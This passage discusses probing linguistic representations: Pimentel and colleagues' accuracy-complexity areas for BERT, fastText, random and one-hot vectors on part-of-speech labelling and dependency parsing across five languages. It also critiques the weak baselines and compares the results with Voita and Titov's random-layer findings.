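The random vectors also give each word type its own vector, but they stay fixed during training. They identify words in the training data as well as one-hot vectors do, yet their area under the accuracy-complexity curve is far smaller when complexity is measured by the nuclear norm. Online coding would have included the stored labels in the description length, wherever training put them, because each new word's label takes bits to encode before the probe has seen it.

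The ranking also depends on the complexity measure. FastText beats BERT under the nuclear norm, loses to it under rank, and ties with it on shuffled labels. One-hot vectors have a smaller total area than BERT in all three columns, so their advantage is limited to the simplest probes.

### Harder tasks

Because they consider part-of-speech labelling too easy, Pimentel and colleagues recommend dependency parsing, in which the probe has to find the parent of every word in a sentence. Their parser scores pairs of word vectors and has no other access to the sentence, so information about context has to come from the representation. With shuffled labels as the measure of complexity, the areas were:

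| Language | BERT | fastText | Random | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| English | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Finnish | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Marathi | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Turkish | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

In English, BERT leads fastText by 0.17, compared with 0.04 for part-of-speech labelling under the same measure. Marathi is the exception, with fastText slightly ahead.

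Harder tasks make memorising words less useful, but they also require stronger probes. Linear probes parsed less well than MLPs, so the MLPs may have computed part of the parse themselves instead of reading it from the representation. When complexity was measured by the nuclear norm, one-hot vectors were again best for the simplest probes, so a harder task does not remove the paradox on its own.

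The baselines are also rather weak. FastText, one-hot and random vectors don't change with the sentence a word appears in, so BERT's lead shows that its vectors contain useful information about context, but not that BERT had to learn grammar to encode it. Including a copy of BERT with random weights as a baseline would have tested whether it did. In Voita and Titov's experiment on dependency labels, random layers alone accounted for about two thirds of the bits that trained ELMo saved.
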